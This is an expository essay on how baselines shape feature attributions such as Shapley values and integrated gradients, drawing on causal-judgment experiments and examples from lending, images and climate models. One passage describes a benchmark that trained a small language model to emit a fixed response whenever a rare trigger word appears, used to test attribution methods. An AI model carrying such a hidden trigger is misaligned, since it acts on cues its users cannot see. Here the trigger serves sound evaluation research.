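Icard and colleagues also thought that deflation counted against explanations based on conversation, which they expected to predict inflation everywhere or no effect. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, have since derived both effects from a model of conversation. Their speaker chooses a reason by considering what the listener will infer from it, and so cites the abnormal cause when both causes were needed and the normal one when either was enough. How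 good a reason is also depends on what the listener already knows. "I was in Rome" explains a suntan to a friend who hadn't heard about the trip, but not to one who knows that it rained in Rome all week. The experiments are stronger evidence for the two effects than for any particular explanation of them.

### The same cases with Shapley values

These studies compare people's judgments with models of causal strength rather than feature attributions, but the comparison with attributions can be worked out in a few lines. Suppose *C* and *A* are both present in the explained case. Among the baselines, they occur independently, *C* with frequency *p* and *A* with frequency *q*.

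When the outcome needs both factors, the average Shapley value of *C* is

$$\phi_C=\tfrac12(1-p)(1+q)$$

This is the formula behind the QII row of the mover-hiring table, and it reproduces both abnormal inflation and supersession.

When either factor suffices, a baseline that includes *C* or *A* already has the outcome. There is no gap to explain, and neither factor gets credit. Only a baseline with neither factor leaves a gap, and whichever factor switches first closes it, so each gets 1/2. Such baselines have a frequency of (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which gives

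$$\phi_C=\phi_A=\tfrac12(1-p)(1-q)$$

Suppose *C* is rare and *A* is common, with *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.9:

| Outcome needs | Factor | Average Shapley value | Causal strength κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both factors | *C* (rare) | 0.855 | 0.99 |
| Both factors | *A* (common) | 0.055 | 0.19 |
| Either factor | *C* (rare) | 0.045 | 0.10 |
| Either factor | *A* (common) | 0.045 | 0.90 |

The two columns use different scales, so only the order within each pair is comparable. Both measures are higher for the rare factor when the causes are joint. When the causes are alternatives, the two factors have equal Shapley values, but the common factor has a much higher causal strength.

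The disagreement extends beyond the tie: as an alternative cause becomes more common among the baselines, its Shapley value falls, reaching zero when every baseline includes it, while people's ratings of it rise. The third step of the argument from baselines to norms, that factors matching the norm recede into the background, therefore holds for joint causes but not for alternative ones.

Suppose a lender declines anyone who has either a recent bankruptcy or utilization above 90 percent, and an applicant has both. The two factors get equal Shapley values, however rare bankruptcy is. If the experiments carry over to lending, people would tend to name the high utilization as the cause. The equal split may serve the applicant better, since fixing only one of the problems wouldn't have secured the loan. Woodward (2026) argues in *What Explains Causal Selection* that selecting a cause is only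 one of many kinds of causal judgment. An attribution can therefore differ from people's selections and still correctly describe what the decision depended on.

The agreement on joint causes is also incomplete. In *Inflated inflation and superseded supersession*, Gill, Kominsky and colleagues tested two further predictions of the causal strength measure with 1,008 participants and found support for both. One is that inflation is greater when the other person has also violated a norm. Under the measure, lowering *p* from 0.9 to 0.1 raises the strength of *C* by 0.72 when *A* is rare (*q* = 0.1) but by only 0.08 when *A* is common (*q* = 0.9). The Shapley value of *C* shows the opposite pattern, rising by 0.44 when *A* is rare and by 0.76 when *A* is common. If Shapley values are expressed as shares of the gap, *C*'s share rises by 44 percentage points in both cases, which doesn't match the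 finding either.

### Games with more than two causes

Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, propose a rival model in which people imagine alternatives that are likely but also close to what happened, and credit a factor according to how strongly it correlates with the outcome across those alternatives. In the version that best fits their experiments, a person keeps each fact as it was 73 percent of the time and otherwise redraws it according to its usual probability.

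With two causes, the correlation model and the causal strength measure make the same predictions about when people will favor the less normal factor. If every fact is redrawn, with *p* = 0.1 for the rare factor and *q* = 0.9 for the common one, the outcome's correlation is 0.94 with the rare factor and 0.10 with the common one when the causes are joint. The two values swap when the causes are alternatives. So Shapley values fail on alternative causes whichever of the two models is right.

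The models differ on how the normality of one alternative cause affects the credit given to the other. Kominsky and colleagues found no effect, as the causal strength measure predicts. But Quillien and Lucas cite experiments by Morris and colleagues (2019) in which people gave an alternative cause more credit when the other one was unlikely. Quillien and Lucas's correlation model predicts this, and so does the Shapley formula, since its score falls as *q* rises.

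To separate the models, Quillien and Lucas used games in which a player draws one ball from each of several urns and wins by getting enough colored balls. Participants first played ten rounds themselves. They then watched someone else win and rated how far each colored ball was the reason, from 1 to 9. Averaging Shapley values over baselines drawn at each game's own odds gives the last column:

| To win, the player needs | Colored balls drawn, by their odds | Average rating | Average Shapley value |
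|---|---|---|---|
| Three of four | Two at 10%; two at 90% | 6.45; 5.35 | 0.39; 0.04 (each) |
| Two of three | 5%; 50%; 95% | 5.52; 6.52; 5.12 | 0.25; 0.23; 0.02 |
| Two of three | 5%; 50% (the 95% draw failed) | 7.65; 6.36 | 0.56; 0.33 |
| Orange and at least one purple | Orange 95%; purple 90%; purple 5% | 7.44; 6.17; 4.11 | 0.048; 0.046; 0.046 |
| Orange and at least one purple | Orange 95%; purple 5% (the 90% draw failed) | 6.95; 7.57 | 0.04; 0.51 |

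The Shapley values rank the same draw first as the participants did in every row except the second, where the 5 percent draw scores slightly higher than the 50 percent one. They exaggerate some differences, such as the one in the first row, where participants' ratings differed by about a point.

The fourth row shows the same problem with alternative causes. Either purple ball would have met the purple condition, so the two have identical Shapley values. Participants rated the likely purple ball about two points higher than the unlikely one. These alternatives are only part of a larger joint condition, so the mismatch can also appear in models that aren't simple either-or rules.

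Neither model fitted people's judgments best in every experiment. The causal strength measure wrongly gave higher scores to the likely draws in the first game and the 95 percent draw in the second row, but it fitted the average ratings slightly better than the correlation model in the game with orange and purple balls. The first game had only 37 participants after exclusions, while the later ones had about 190 to 290 per condition. Quillien and Lucas also reanalyzed nine earlier studies, including one in which people rated how much each state Joe Biden won in 2020 had caused him to win the presidency. Their model fitted the average judgments well in all nine.

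Not every experiment finds an effect of frequency. Quillien and Lucas cite work by Kirfel and Lagnado in which people considered likely and unlikely events equally causal. In *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, Kirfel and Lagnado raise the possible complication that experiments often neglect what the people in the story know.

### Causes that no baseline can separate

People's choice of cause sometimes depends on a process that the model's inputs and outputs don't show. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary Old Boys' Club Bank that checks a man's credit score and rejects everyone else outright. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit. Urbaniak and colleagues consider it obvious that her gender was the cause, since the bank never looked at her credit. They say SHAP and similar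 tools tend to divide the responsibility roughly evenly between her gender and her credit.

This follows from the formula for alternative causes. Judged only by its decisions, the bank rejects anyone who is a woman or has bad credit, and Alice meets both conditions. A man with good credit is the only baseline whose outcome differs from hers, and the two features split that difference equally. Every other baseline applicant is also rejected, so both features get zero. No baseline or mixture of baselines can therefore attribute more of the rejection to gender than to the unchecked credit score.

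Urbaniak and colleagues get the intuitive answer by modeling the bank's procedure. They imagine changing Alice's gender while holding fixed the fact that she never failed a credit check, in which case she would have received the loan. Their measure ranks gender above credit when it holds such facts fixed, but otherwise ranks credit higher. Distinguishing the two causes requires a fact about how the bank reached its decision, and a baseline contains only input values.

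*Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* discusses a case in which Mike knocks over a bottle and Peter stops Jack from catching it. The spill needed both actions, but most people would say Mike caused it more than Peter did. Under the joint-cause formula, Mike gets more credit than Peter only if knocking over the bottle is less common among the baselines than blocking the catch. Baselines can be chosen to give that result, but people might actually judge Mike the greater cause because he started the fall and Peter only interfered with a rescue.

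### When the norm is a rule

Bear and Knobe (2017) describe people's sense of what is normal as a blend of what is usual and what is ideal. A baseline sampled from data reflects only what is usual, so attribution scores based on it may identify the wrong cause.

Attribution scores can differ from people's choice of cause, as in Roxborough and Cumby's version of the pen story, where professors always take pens and assistants never do. If the reference distribution consists of ordinary days, the professor's behavior on the day of the shortage matches every baseline and the assistant's matches none, so the assistant gets a Shapley value of 1 and the professor gets 0. Participants tended to choose the professor as the cause.

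Defenders of the analogy can reply that a baseline need not be an average. If the baseline is a day on which everyone follows the rules, the assistant takes a pen and the professor doesn't. The professor then gets 1 and the assistant gets 0, as participants' judgments suggest. The baseline can also mix rule-following days, with weight *w*, and ordinary days, with weight 1 − *w*. The professor then gets *w* and the assistant gets 1 − *w*, so the professor scores higher whenever *w* is more than half.

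This reply works, but it makes someone responsible for choosing both the rules and the weight. Icard and colleagues leave open how people combine the two kinds of norm, so their experiments don't supply a value for *w*. In lending, the rules are also incomplete. They require borrowers to pay on time but not to have had credit for ten years, and a baseline still needs a value for file age.

### What readers do with the comparison

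Participants in the experiments knew the rules of the stories and games, and usually knew how likely or permissible each factor was. Someone reading the reasons for a credit denial may not know how the model works or what comparison group it used. The experiments therefore support a claim about how people choose causes, but they only indirectly support one about how people read attributions.

Some studies show which comparisons users want. Miller cites studies in which users of context-aware software and of a virtual aviation pilot wanted to know why the system hadn't done something else. In another study, some intensive-care clinicians using a diagnostic system asked to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis. They were in effect asking for a baseline close to the current case. Merrick and Taly draw on norm theory for their advice about choosing references,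 but they support that advice with case studies of three models rather than tests on readers.

A direct test would show people the same model and the same declined applicant. One group would see reasons computed against all applicants, and the other would see reasons computed against approved applicants. Half of each group would also learn which baseline was used. Researchers could then ask whom people thought the applicant was being compared with and what the applicant should change. If people assume a comparison with the expected case when none is stated, those who don't learn the baseline should give similar answers to the first question whichever baseline the software used.

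## Tests with zero and average baselines

On a rival account, a baseline represents missing information, like a blank form, rather than a case for comparison. An attribution then shows what each entry adds to the form. On this view, readers don't need to ask whom the applicant is being compared with, and calling the baseline a norm would be a mistake.

The original argument for black images and zero vectors comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), in which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced integrated gradients. They observed that when people blame something for an outcome, they imagine what would have happened without it. They wanted the baseline to represent that absence, so they required it to have a neutral prediction and carry no signal of its own. For image classifiers they suggested an all-black image, and for text models a vector of zeros in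 place of each word's numerical code.

Both requirements can be tested. If a black image or a row of zeros really is a blank, the model should produce a neutral output for it, and features whose values match it should contribute nothing to a prediction.

### Black pixels and stopped hearts

A feature at its baseline value gets no credit, so a black baseline gives none to black pixels, even when the object in the picture is black. Hsieh and colleagues point out that explanations tuned to such a baseline favor bright pixels and often leave out important dark objects, such as a dark-colored dog. Their example of a handwritten "2", white on black, shows that the problem also affects the empty background. Filling in certain black areas with white would turn the 2 into a 0, an 8 or a 9, so the classifier's answer depends on those areas staying empty, but a black baseline gives them no credit.

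In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues found that images have the same coding problem as file age in the loan example. They built two networks that classified digits identically, but one took pixels coded from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. A vector of zeros is a black image for the first network and a white one for the second, so integrated gradients with a zero baseline gave different explanations for the same predictions. The explanations matched when both networks used a black image as the baseline.

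Pascal Sturmfels, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee tried several replacements for the black image in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020). They kept the classifier and the photograph fixed and looked at how the highlighted pixels changed:

- Another solid color only moves the blind spot. A white baseline ignores white pixels.
- A blurred copy of the photograph has no single blind color, but smooth regions barely change when blurred, so they get little credit and sharp edges get a lot.
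- Uniform noise, in which every pixel takes a random color, favors no color in particular, but each random draw gives a somewhat different picture.
- Gaussian noise added to the photograph itself leaves much of the original visible, so it is hard to describe as missing information.

None of these is clearly the blank that the 2017 argument called for. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested whether such images are blank to a classifier by feeding the baseline images alone to a standard image network. For most of them, the network confidently named a class. If a solid or noisy image carried no information, the network should have spread its prediction almost evenly over the classes.

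They then searched for an image that was empty to the network, meaning that it sent only zeros into the final layer. They repeated the search for nine networks, and the resulting images varied greatly with the network's design and training. So an image that is blank to one network can be informative to another, and a person can't tell by looking at the image which networks it is blank to.

The problem is easier to see in tabular data. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for explanation methods, mentions a model that predicts heart disease from a patient's heart rate. A rate of zero means that the heart has stopped, so it should get a lot of credit for the prediction, but a zero baseline gives it none. The same problem arises when a loan applicant has no income. That may be the main reason the lender said no, but a zero baseline guarantees that the explanation won't include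 it. Zero debt has the opposite effect, as the first loan example showed.

The missing-information account also poorly describes how people pick causes. In the fire example, a baseline with neither match nor oxygen splits the credit equally, but people name the match as the cause. Absence is a good baseline for the match because lit matches are usually absent.

In some kinds of data, a blank is an ordinary input. Text is the best example, since a sentence can lose a word and still be a sentence. For their language-model test, Lee and colleagues used an empty string or a space as the baseline instead of a vector of zeros because they thought it more natural and neutral. They had trained a small language model to give one fixed response whenever a particular rare word appeared in the prompt, so they knew which word deserved the credit. They then deleted words one at a time and observed the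 output. In the version of the model they had trained hardest to respond to the trigger word, this method gave that word all the credit.

Even there, the attribution method mattered as well as the baseline. Integrated gradients, with the same empty baseline and the same model, assigned only 4 percent of the credit to the trigger, probably because the method follows a straight line from the empty baseline to the word, and the points in between don't correspond to anything in the language.

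An empty text also works as a norm, because an explanation can cite what the prompt adds to it and treat what the two share as background. The missing-information account is right about where this norm comes from, but the baseline still has the same function.

### When the average replaces zero

An average baseline avoids the most obvious absurdities, since the average applicant has an income and some debts. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, used simulated data to show how much changes when it takes the place of zero. They generated outcomes from a known equation,

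$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \text{noise}$$

and trained a neural network on 2,000 examples. The first feature averages 0 and the second averages 2, with the same spread. The third ranges evenly from −1 to 2, and the fourth is 1 in 40 percent of cases and 0 in the rest. They then explained the network's predictions for 1,000 new cases with integrated gradients, once from a baseline of zeros and once from the average of each feature.

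The second feature changed most. Measured from zero, it contributes about 2 on average, because its typical value is 2. Measured from its own average, its contributions center on zero. The equation shows what this can do to a single explanation. Suppose that the network has learned it perfectly and that a case has the values 1, 2.5, 1 and 0:

| Baseline | Score gap | *X*₁ | *X*₂ | *X*₃ | *X*₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
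| Zero on every feature | 4.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of every feature | 1.85 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.4 |

The second feature ranks first by a wide margin in the first row and third in the second. Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines are the main reason explanation methods disagree about the same prediction, and that someone could choose a baseline to raise or lower a particular feature's rank.

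The next experiment concerned how analysts prepare data. Analysts often standardize a feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its spread, so that a value of zero means "average". A user who leaves the software's baseline at zero therefore gets an average baseline with standardized inputs and a baseline of zero in the original units with raw inputs, without choosing either.

Koenen and Wright trained networks on data prepared in several ways, 200 times for each setting, and measured how closely the attributions tracked the true effects. With raw inputs, or inputs only rescaled to the range from −1 to 1, attributions from a zero baseline tracked the effects less closely as the effects became less linear. Switching to an average baseline removed most of this decline.

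That result favors the average, but for a reason that has little to do with explanation. The experiment measured agreement by correlation. In a model that adds up separate effects, changing the baseline shifts all of a feature's attributions by the same amount, and correlation ignores such shifts. So zero probably scored lower because the networks behaved erratically there, far from their training data. The experiment shows that an average baseline is safer to compute with, but it couldn't have shown that "compared with average" is the better question. The simulations also left out correlated features and interactions, which are common in real credit data.

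### Averages that describe nobody

The fourth value of the average in the table above is 0.4, which no case in the data can have. The average applicant in the earlier loan example similarly had 0.4 late payments. Sarpong and Commey note that the average photograph in ImageNet, a large collection for training image classifiers, is a uniform gray rectangle. An average takes each feature separately, so its values may not make sense together.

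The Lorenz-63 equations describe a simplified fluid with three changing quantities, and over time the state traces out two lobes. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* reports on a neural network that learned to forecast this system almost perfectly. A zero baseline explains the forecast by contrast with a state the system never visits, in which all three quantities are zero. The average state falls between the two lobes and may be just as unreachable.

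Near the middle of the butterfly, tiny changes in two of the quantities determine which lobe the system will enter next. Both quantities are close to zero there, and zero is also close to their average, so either baseline gives them small attributions just where they most affect what follows. Over 500 sampled states, attributions from methods with a built-in reference had almost no correlation (between −0.08 and 0.02) with the network's sensitivity to small changes. Both measures are correct, but they measure different things, and a forecaster who wants to know what could switch the system to the other lobe needs the sensitivities.

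The Lorenz-63 experiment compares families of methods, so it can't separate the effect of the baseline from the effect of the method. The same article describes an older experiment that can. Mamalakis and colleagues (2023) trained a network to estimate the global temperature for a year from a map of temperatures, and then changed only the baseline:

- Against a map of zeros, the question was why the network predicted 15.4°C rather than 0°C. The attributions covered the tropics and subtropics, where the sun is strongest.
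- Against the average map for 1850–1880, the question was why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period. Land and the mid-latitude oceans stood out.
- Against the map for 2025, the question was why 2022 was 0.3°C cooler, and all the attributions were small.

The 1850–1880 average is a norm in the full sense, since climate scientists use that period to say what the temperature would ordinarily have been. It is the only one of the three baselines that addresses what most people mean when they ask why a year was warm, because someone chose the period with that question in mind. An average over all the years in the data would have been a different norm.

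Averages are also biased toward the majority when one outcome is much more common than the other. Suppose that 95 of every 100 past borrowers repaid their loans and had missed 0.2 payments on average, while the 5 who defaulted had missed 4. The overall average is 0.39, much closer to the average for those who repaid. An average baseline therefore makes the majority's habits the standard of normality, and explanations for the minority mostly list departures from those habits.

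That may be what a lender wants, but it depends on the mix of cases in the file. When defaults are rare, analysts often rebalance their data to give a model enough of them to learn from. If they make the groups with and without defaults equal in size, the average rises to 2.1 missed payments. An applicant with one missed payment is then below the baseline instead of above it. In a model that counts missed payments as a risk, the same missed payment changes from a reason for denial to a point in the applicant's favor.

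### Baselines with a neutral prediction

The other requirement from 2017, a neutral prediction, has held up better than black images have. *Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026) bases the choice of baseline entirely on it. The neutral prediction is the best guess for someone who knows nothing about the particular case. This is the average outcome when the model predicts a number, or the overall share of each class when it sorts cases into classes.

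An average input needn't have a neutral prediction. Hentschel's example is the model

$$f(x_1,x_2)=(x_1-1)^2+x_2$$

where both features average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. The average outcome is 2, but the average input scores only 1. Squaring causes the difference, because values of *x*₁ far from 1 in either direction raise the outcome and never cancel out. An average baseline therefore starts the explanation from the wrong place, by this standard, and misstates the size of the gap for every case.

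Many inputs do score exactly 2. In this example they form a curve, and choosing one point on it would be arbitrary. Hentschel uses real cases instead, in four steps:

1. Compute the model's prediction for every case in the data.
2. Give each case a weight that is larger the closer its prediction is to neutral.
3. Adjust the weights slightly so that the weighted average prediction is exactly neutral.
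4. Compute integrated gradients from each case and take the weighted average.

The input at (0, 0) is the average input, so an average baseline leaves nothing to explain and both features get zero. Against Hentschel's weighted cases, the same input scores 1 point below neutral, with −0.56 attributed to the first feature and −0.44 to the second. A person can be average on every feature and still get an unusual prediction, and only the second explanation can show this.

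How much the choice of baseline matters depends on the model. Hentschel found that all the reasonable baselines gave broadly similar attributions for a nearly linear model of house prices in Ames, Iowa. For small images of handwritten digits, averaging over many real images gave similar overall results whether or not the weights favored neutral images. An all-black baseline gave sharply different attributions.

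The proposal usefully settles the size of the gap, but it is less firm on how to divide the gap among the features. In the earlier loan example, three baselines all scored 15.5 but each produced a different main reason for the denial, so a neutral score alone doesn't determine the main reason. Hentschel settles this by averaging over whoever happens to score near neutral. The article then measures the bias of other baselines by their distance from this average, so its finding that they are biased depends on already accepting the average as correct.

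Computing a neutral prediction requires choosing a population, although Hentschel presents it as the one starting point that adds no further information. In Merrick and Taly's lending data, the average predicted risk was much higher among all applications than among accepted ones. Either average could serve as the neutral prediction, and both are statistical norms. Hentschel allows for this by treating "why was this application rejected rather than accepted?" as a separate question, with accepted applications as its reference. So the best remaining version of the missing-information account starts from what someone would expect before seeing the case, which is close to what Kahneman and Miller meant by a norm.

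### Tests that need a baseline of their own

One way to choose a baseline is to compute explanations from several and keep the explanation that describes the model most faithfully, but the usual test of faithfulness, called deletion, itself requires a baseline. Deletion removes features one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and records the model's score after each removal. A good explanation should make the score fall quickly, so a lower total of the recorded scores is better. Because the model can't run with a feature missing, the test replaces each removed feature with a baseline value.

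The declined applicant whose score of 30 was explained from four baselines shows the consequence. A zero baseline ranked utilization first, late payments second and file age last, and the average of all applicants gave the reverse order. These are the deletion totals for the two rankings:

| Ranking under test | Removed features become zero | Removed features become average |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization, late payments, file age (from the zero baseline) | −10 | 53 |
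| File age, late payments, utilization (from the average baseline) | 70 | 43 |

Each ranking beats the other when the test uses its baseline. The test can detect an explanation that misdescribes the model, but here both explanations describe the three-term formula exactly, so the test detects only whether an explanation's baseline matches its own.

Picard and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models. If removal means setting a feature to zero, the best possible rankings come from methods that multiply each weight by the feature's value, as integrated gradients does from a zero baseline. If removal means adding random noise, the applicant's own values drop out and only the weights matter, so a different set of methods comes out on top. (The noise in their proof is positive on average and so raises the score for a positive weight. Strictly, the best order would then run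 from the smallest weight to the largest, but it still depends on the weights alone.)

They then scored more than 15 explanation methods by deletion on ResNet50, a widely used image network, with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They repeated the scoring using each of 11 baselines, including zeros, the average and median colors of the data, several kinds of noise, and shuffled pixels. They consider deletion unreliable for comparing methods because the rankings changed so much from one baseline to another. The rankings were equally unstable on a vision transformer, a network with a different design. The explanation methods kept their default settings throughout, so only the baseline inside the test changed.

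Insertion reverses deletion by starting from a picture that is all baseline and putting back the highest-ranked pixels first. Its rankings were much steadier on ResNet50, but Picard and colleagues found that about 80 percent of the insertion score came from pictures unlike anything in the network's training data. They judged this by how far each picture was, in the network's internal representation, from the nearest training image. Insertion mostly rewards making the picture resemble the training data quickly. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, which other researchers had proposed as a remedy, didn't produce stable rankings.

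They trace the difficulty to two requirements for a baseline. It should remove the information in a region, and it should leave an image that the network can process normally. The standard baselines that did better at the first did worse at the second. Filling the region with realistic scenery from an image generator doesn't solve the problem. If a network recognizes huskies by the snow behind them, a generator will replace the snow with more snow, and the test will show no effect from removing it. The image they designed to be empty for a particular network balanced the two requirements better than the standard baselines did, but a new one has to be made for each network.

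Benchmarks with known right answers can have a baseline built into those answers, even though they are meant to avoid these arguments. Lee and colleagues wrote their test models by hand, so they knew exactly how each one worked. For most of the models, they defined the correct attribution as the change in output when a feature is set to zero, since people typically consider zero neutral. One test covers cases like the stopped heart, where a value of zero changes the prediction and so should get credit. But by the published formula, the correct attribution for a feature that is already zero is zero, because setting it to zero changes nothing.

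Integrated gradients from a zero baseline has the same blind spot, and it got a perfect score on the hand-written version of that test. The benchmark drops the zero baseline only for its true-or-false models, because their features are coded as −1 for "false" and 1 for "true" and can't be zero. For those models, the correct answers come from comparing a "true" output with an all-false case and a "false" output with an all-true case.

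## Tests with baselines sampled from a population

Real records make more plausible baselines than zeros or averages do. In a sample of past applicants, no one has 0.4 late payments, and anyone with no income is a real person who applied. A feature attribution against such a sample averages the comparisons with each record drawn, so whatever is frequent in the data counts as normal.

### How frequency becomes the norm

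Suppose a lender's model adds 10 points of risk for a missed payment in the past year, whatever else is in the applicant's file. For an applicant who missed one, the missed payment's contribution is 0 against a baseline applicant who also missed one and 10 against a baseline applicant who didn't. If 10 percent of the sample missed a payment, the average contribution is 9. If 70 percent did, it is 3. The model adds the same 10 points in both cases, but the contribution attributed to the missed payment is a third as large when most of the sample missed one too.

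Merrick and Taly observe that methods that sample baselines from a population give too little credit to features with common values, and treat this as an artifact of the data. This is a drawback when a behavior is both common and against the rules, as in the pen experiments. If most applicants miss payments, the explanation is likely to rank another feature above missed payments.

### Three models compared with their own data

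Merrick and Taly apply norm theory to Shapley baselines by letting the predictions for the references play the part of the normal outcomes with which people contrast a surprising one. Their framework has three steps:

1. Formulate a question that says which references to compare with.
2. Approximate the answer by drawing references and computing Shapley values against each one.
3. Explain the whole collection of results, including how uncertain and how spread out they are.

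They tried it on three models, each an ensemble of decision trees with five features.

Merrick and Taly examined why the Adult Income model, which predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, gave a surprisingly low score to a well-educated person. When they drew references from the real population, marital status contributed the most (−0.10) and capital gain contributed only −0.03. They then drew each feature's value uniformly from its whole range, as one published method does. Capital gain now contributed −0.79, slightly more than the whole gap between the person's score and the average reference score, and no other feature contributed more than 0.04 in either direction.

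Like over 90 percent of the people in the data, the person had no capital gains. Uniform sampling almost never draws a value of exactly zero, so nearly all the imaginary references had capital gains, and their average predicted chance of a high income was 0.82, compared with 0.24 in the real population. The resulting explanation blames a low prediction on the absence of something few people have. Uniform references did better in the mover-hiring example, where they gave equal credit to two features that the model treated alike. Uniform sampling ignores how common each value is, which is useful for questions about the model's logic but misleading for questions about an actual person.

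The Lending Club model predicts loan defaults. When the rejected high-income borrower mentioned earlier was compared with all applications, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed about 0.00. When the borrower was compared with accepted applications only, they contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts contributed most both times, at 0.10 and 0.11, but the three features that had seemed irrelevant made up almost a third of the gap in the second comparison.

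### When one average hides opposite comparisons

The third model predicts how many bicycles people will rent in a given hour. Merrick and Taly explained its prediction of 210 rentals for 9 p.m. on a day in May. When they compared it with the whole data set, the hour contributed only 3 rentals and the temperature 47, so the hour looked unimportant. Yet the hour had the largest contribution, positive or negative, in over 60 percent of the individual comparisons.

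To find out what the average was hiding, they sorted the references into five clusters, putting together those that produced similar attributions:

| References | Average prediction | Hour | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 151 | +3 | +47 |
| 27.6% of them | 28 | +140 | +32 |
| 32.5% | 131 | +31 | +38 |
| 16.5% | 128 | −57 | +107 |
| 12.9% | 309 | −86 | +14 |
| 10.5% | 375 | −247 | +58 |

The cluster averaging 28 rentals presumably contains the hours after midnight, and the cluster averaging 375 presumably contains the rush hours. Nine in the evening is much busier than the first and much quieter than the second, so the two effects nearly cancel.

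Clustering also changes the interpretation of the other two models. In Adult Income, 55.3 percent of the references scored about as low as the person being explained, so comparisons with them explained almost nothing and diluted the other comparisons in the average. Capital gain's average attribution of −0.03 came almost entirely from 4.4 percent of the references, for which it was −0.70. Education averaged −0.01, but it counted in the person's favor in comparisons with one cluster (+0.08) and heavily against them in comparisons with another (−0.47). In Lending Club, the attribution for debt-to-income ratio averaged 0.00 but ranged from −0.06 to +0.04 across clusters.

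The clusters show the problem well but don't fully solve it. Merrick and Taly chose the number of clusters, five, arbitrarily. A single cluster would reproduce the overall average, and one cluster per reference would leave every comparison separate. The method also groups references by the attributions they produce, so someone still has to work out who is in each cluster and which cluster the question is about.

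### Expected gradients

Integrated gradients has its own version of a population sample. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced it under the name expected gradients, mainly because a black baseline gives no credit to black pixels. They average integrated gradients over references *r* drawn from the data distribution *D*:

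$$EG_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{r\sim D,\ \alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-r_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(r+\alpha(x-r)\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

To compute a feature's attribution, a program draws a reference at random and picks a random point on the straight line from it to the explained case. It takes the slope of the model's output with respect to the feature at that point and multiplies it by the feature's value in the case minus its value in the reference. It repeats this many times and averages the results. The attributions of all the features add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output over the references.

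Suppose a network's score for the digit "2" falls steadily by 3 points as a certain background pixel goes from black to white, and that the pixel is white in 30 percent of the training images and black in the rest. In a picture of a 2 where the pixel is black, a black baseline gives it an attribution of 0. Expected gradients gives it 0.9, because 30 percent of the comparisons are with images where the pixel is white, and each of those contributes 3 points to the average. Sampling avoids giving 0 to every pixel of one color, but it still gives 0 to any pixel that never varies in the data, such as a corner pixel that is always black, however strongly the network would react to a white one.

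Erion and colleagues wanted a method fast enough to use during training, so that they could penalize a network for implausible attributions. A single random reference per example was enough, since the errors average out over many examples. Expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of 18 benchmarks with synthetic data, mostly by small margins. The benchmarks replaced removed features with averages, resampled values or estimates based on the other features. These replacements all come from the data, which probably favors expected gradients, because its references come from the data too.

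A population is the wrong reference when the goal is to explain a difference from one specific case. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) deals with banks that want to know why a forecast changed between two runs. If the first run is the only reference, expected gradients estimates ordinary integrated gradients and explains exactly that change. With a broader set of references, it explains how the second run differs from an average forecast instead of from the first run.

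### How much the draw matters

Comparing a case with every record in a large data set is slow, so analysts usually compare it with a sample, often of about 100 records. A different sample gives a slightly different norm. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* describes a loan applicant to whom a neural network assigned a 94 percent probability of being a bad credit risk. One run of the software attributed this mainly to the loan amount, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan. A second run, with the same model and application, ranked her savings, checking account and credit history highest.

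Alice is an extreme case. Across the German credit data she comes from, two runs disagreed about the leading feature only 4.4 percent of the time. But with the same type of network on Give Me Some Credit, a larger data set for predicting serious delinquency, they disagreed 42.9 percent of the time. The set of three leading features differed in 49 percent of comparisons with 100 background records and in 19 percent with 1,600. Some of Alice's instability may come from the software also sampling which feature combinations to try. Give Me Some Credit has only ten features, few enough to try every combination, so most of the disagreement there probably comes from redrawing the background records.

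Larger samples also made attributions more stable in medical data. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, trained a network to predict deaths in intensive care and redrew the background 100 times at each of several sizes. The total variance of the attributions for age fell from 153 with 100 records to 11 with 1,000. The most and least important features kept their ranks more consistently than those in the middle. That is unsurprising, since a small shift can swap two features with nearly equal contributions.

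How large a sample has to be depends on the model and the data. *Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds* (2026), a study of a detector on the Hubble Space Telescope, found no gain in reliability beyond 250 records. Merrick and Taly recommend reporting a confidence interval, which needs only the spread *s* of the individual attributions and the number of references *N*:

$$\text{average}\pm\frac{1.96\,s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

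With 100 references, the interval for the hour in the bicycle example ran from −36 to 15, so even its sign was unknown. With the full test set, it ran from 0.0 to 5.1. The interval became ten times narrower, which takes about a hundred times as many references. But the more precise figure is no more informative about the evening's prediction, because the busy and quiet hours still cancel.

Some analysts avoid the noise by replacing the sample with a fixed summary, often made with *k*-means, which condenses the data into a set number of representative points. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, this made runs agree much more often with one another but less often with the result from the full data. For a decision tree trained on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features under *k*-means differed from those under the full data in 89 percent of comparisons, compared with 6 percent for plain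 random samples. The representative points need not be real records, so the summary replaces the population with a somewhat different one, and the more consistent results are relative to a norm that nobody chose.

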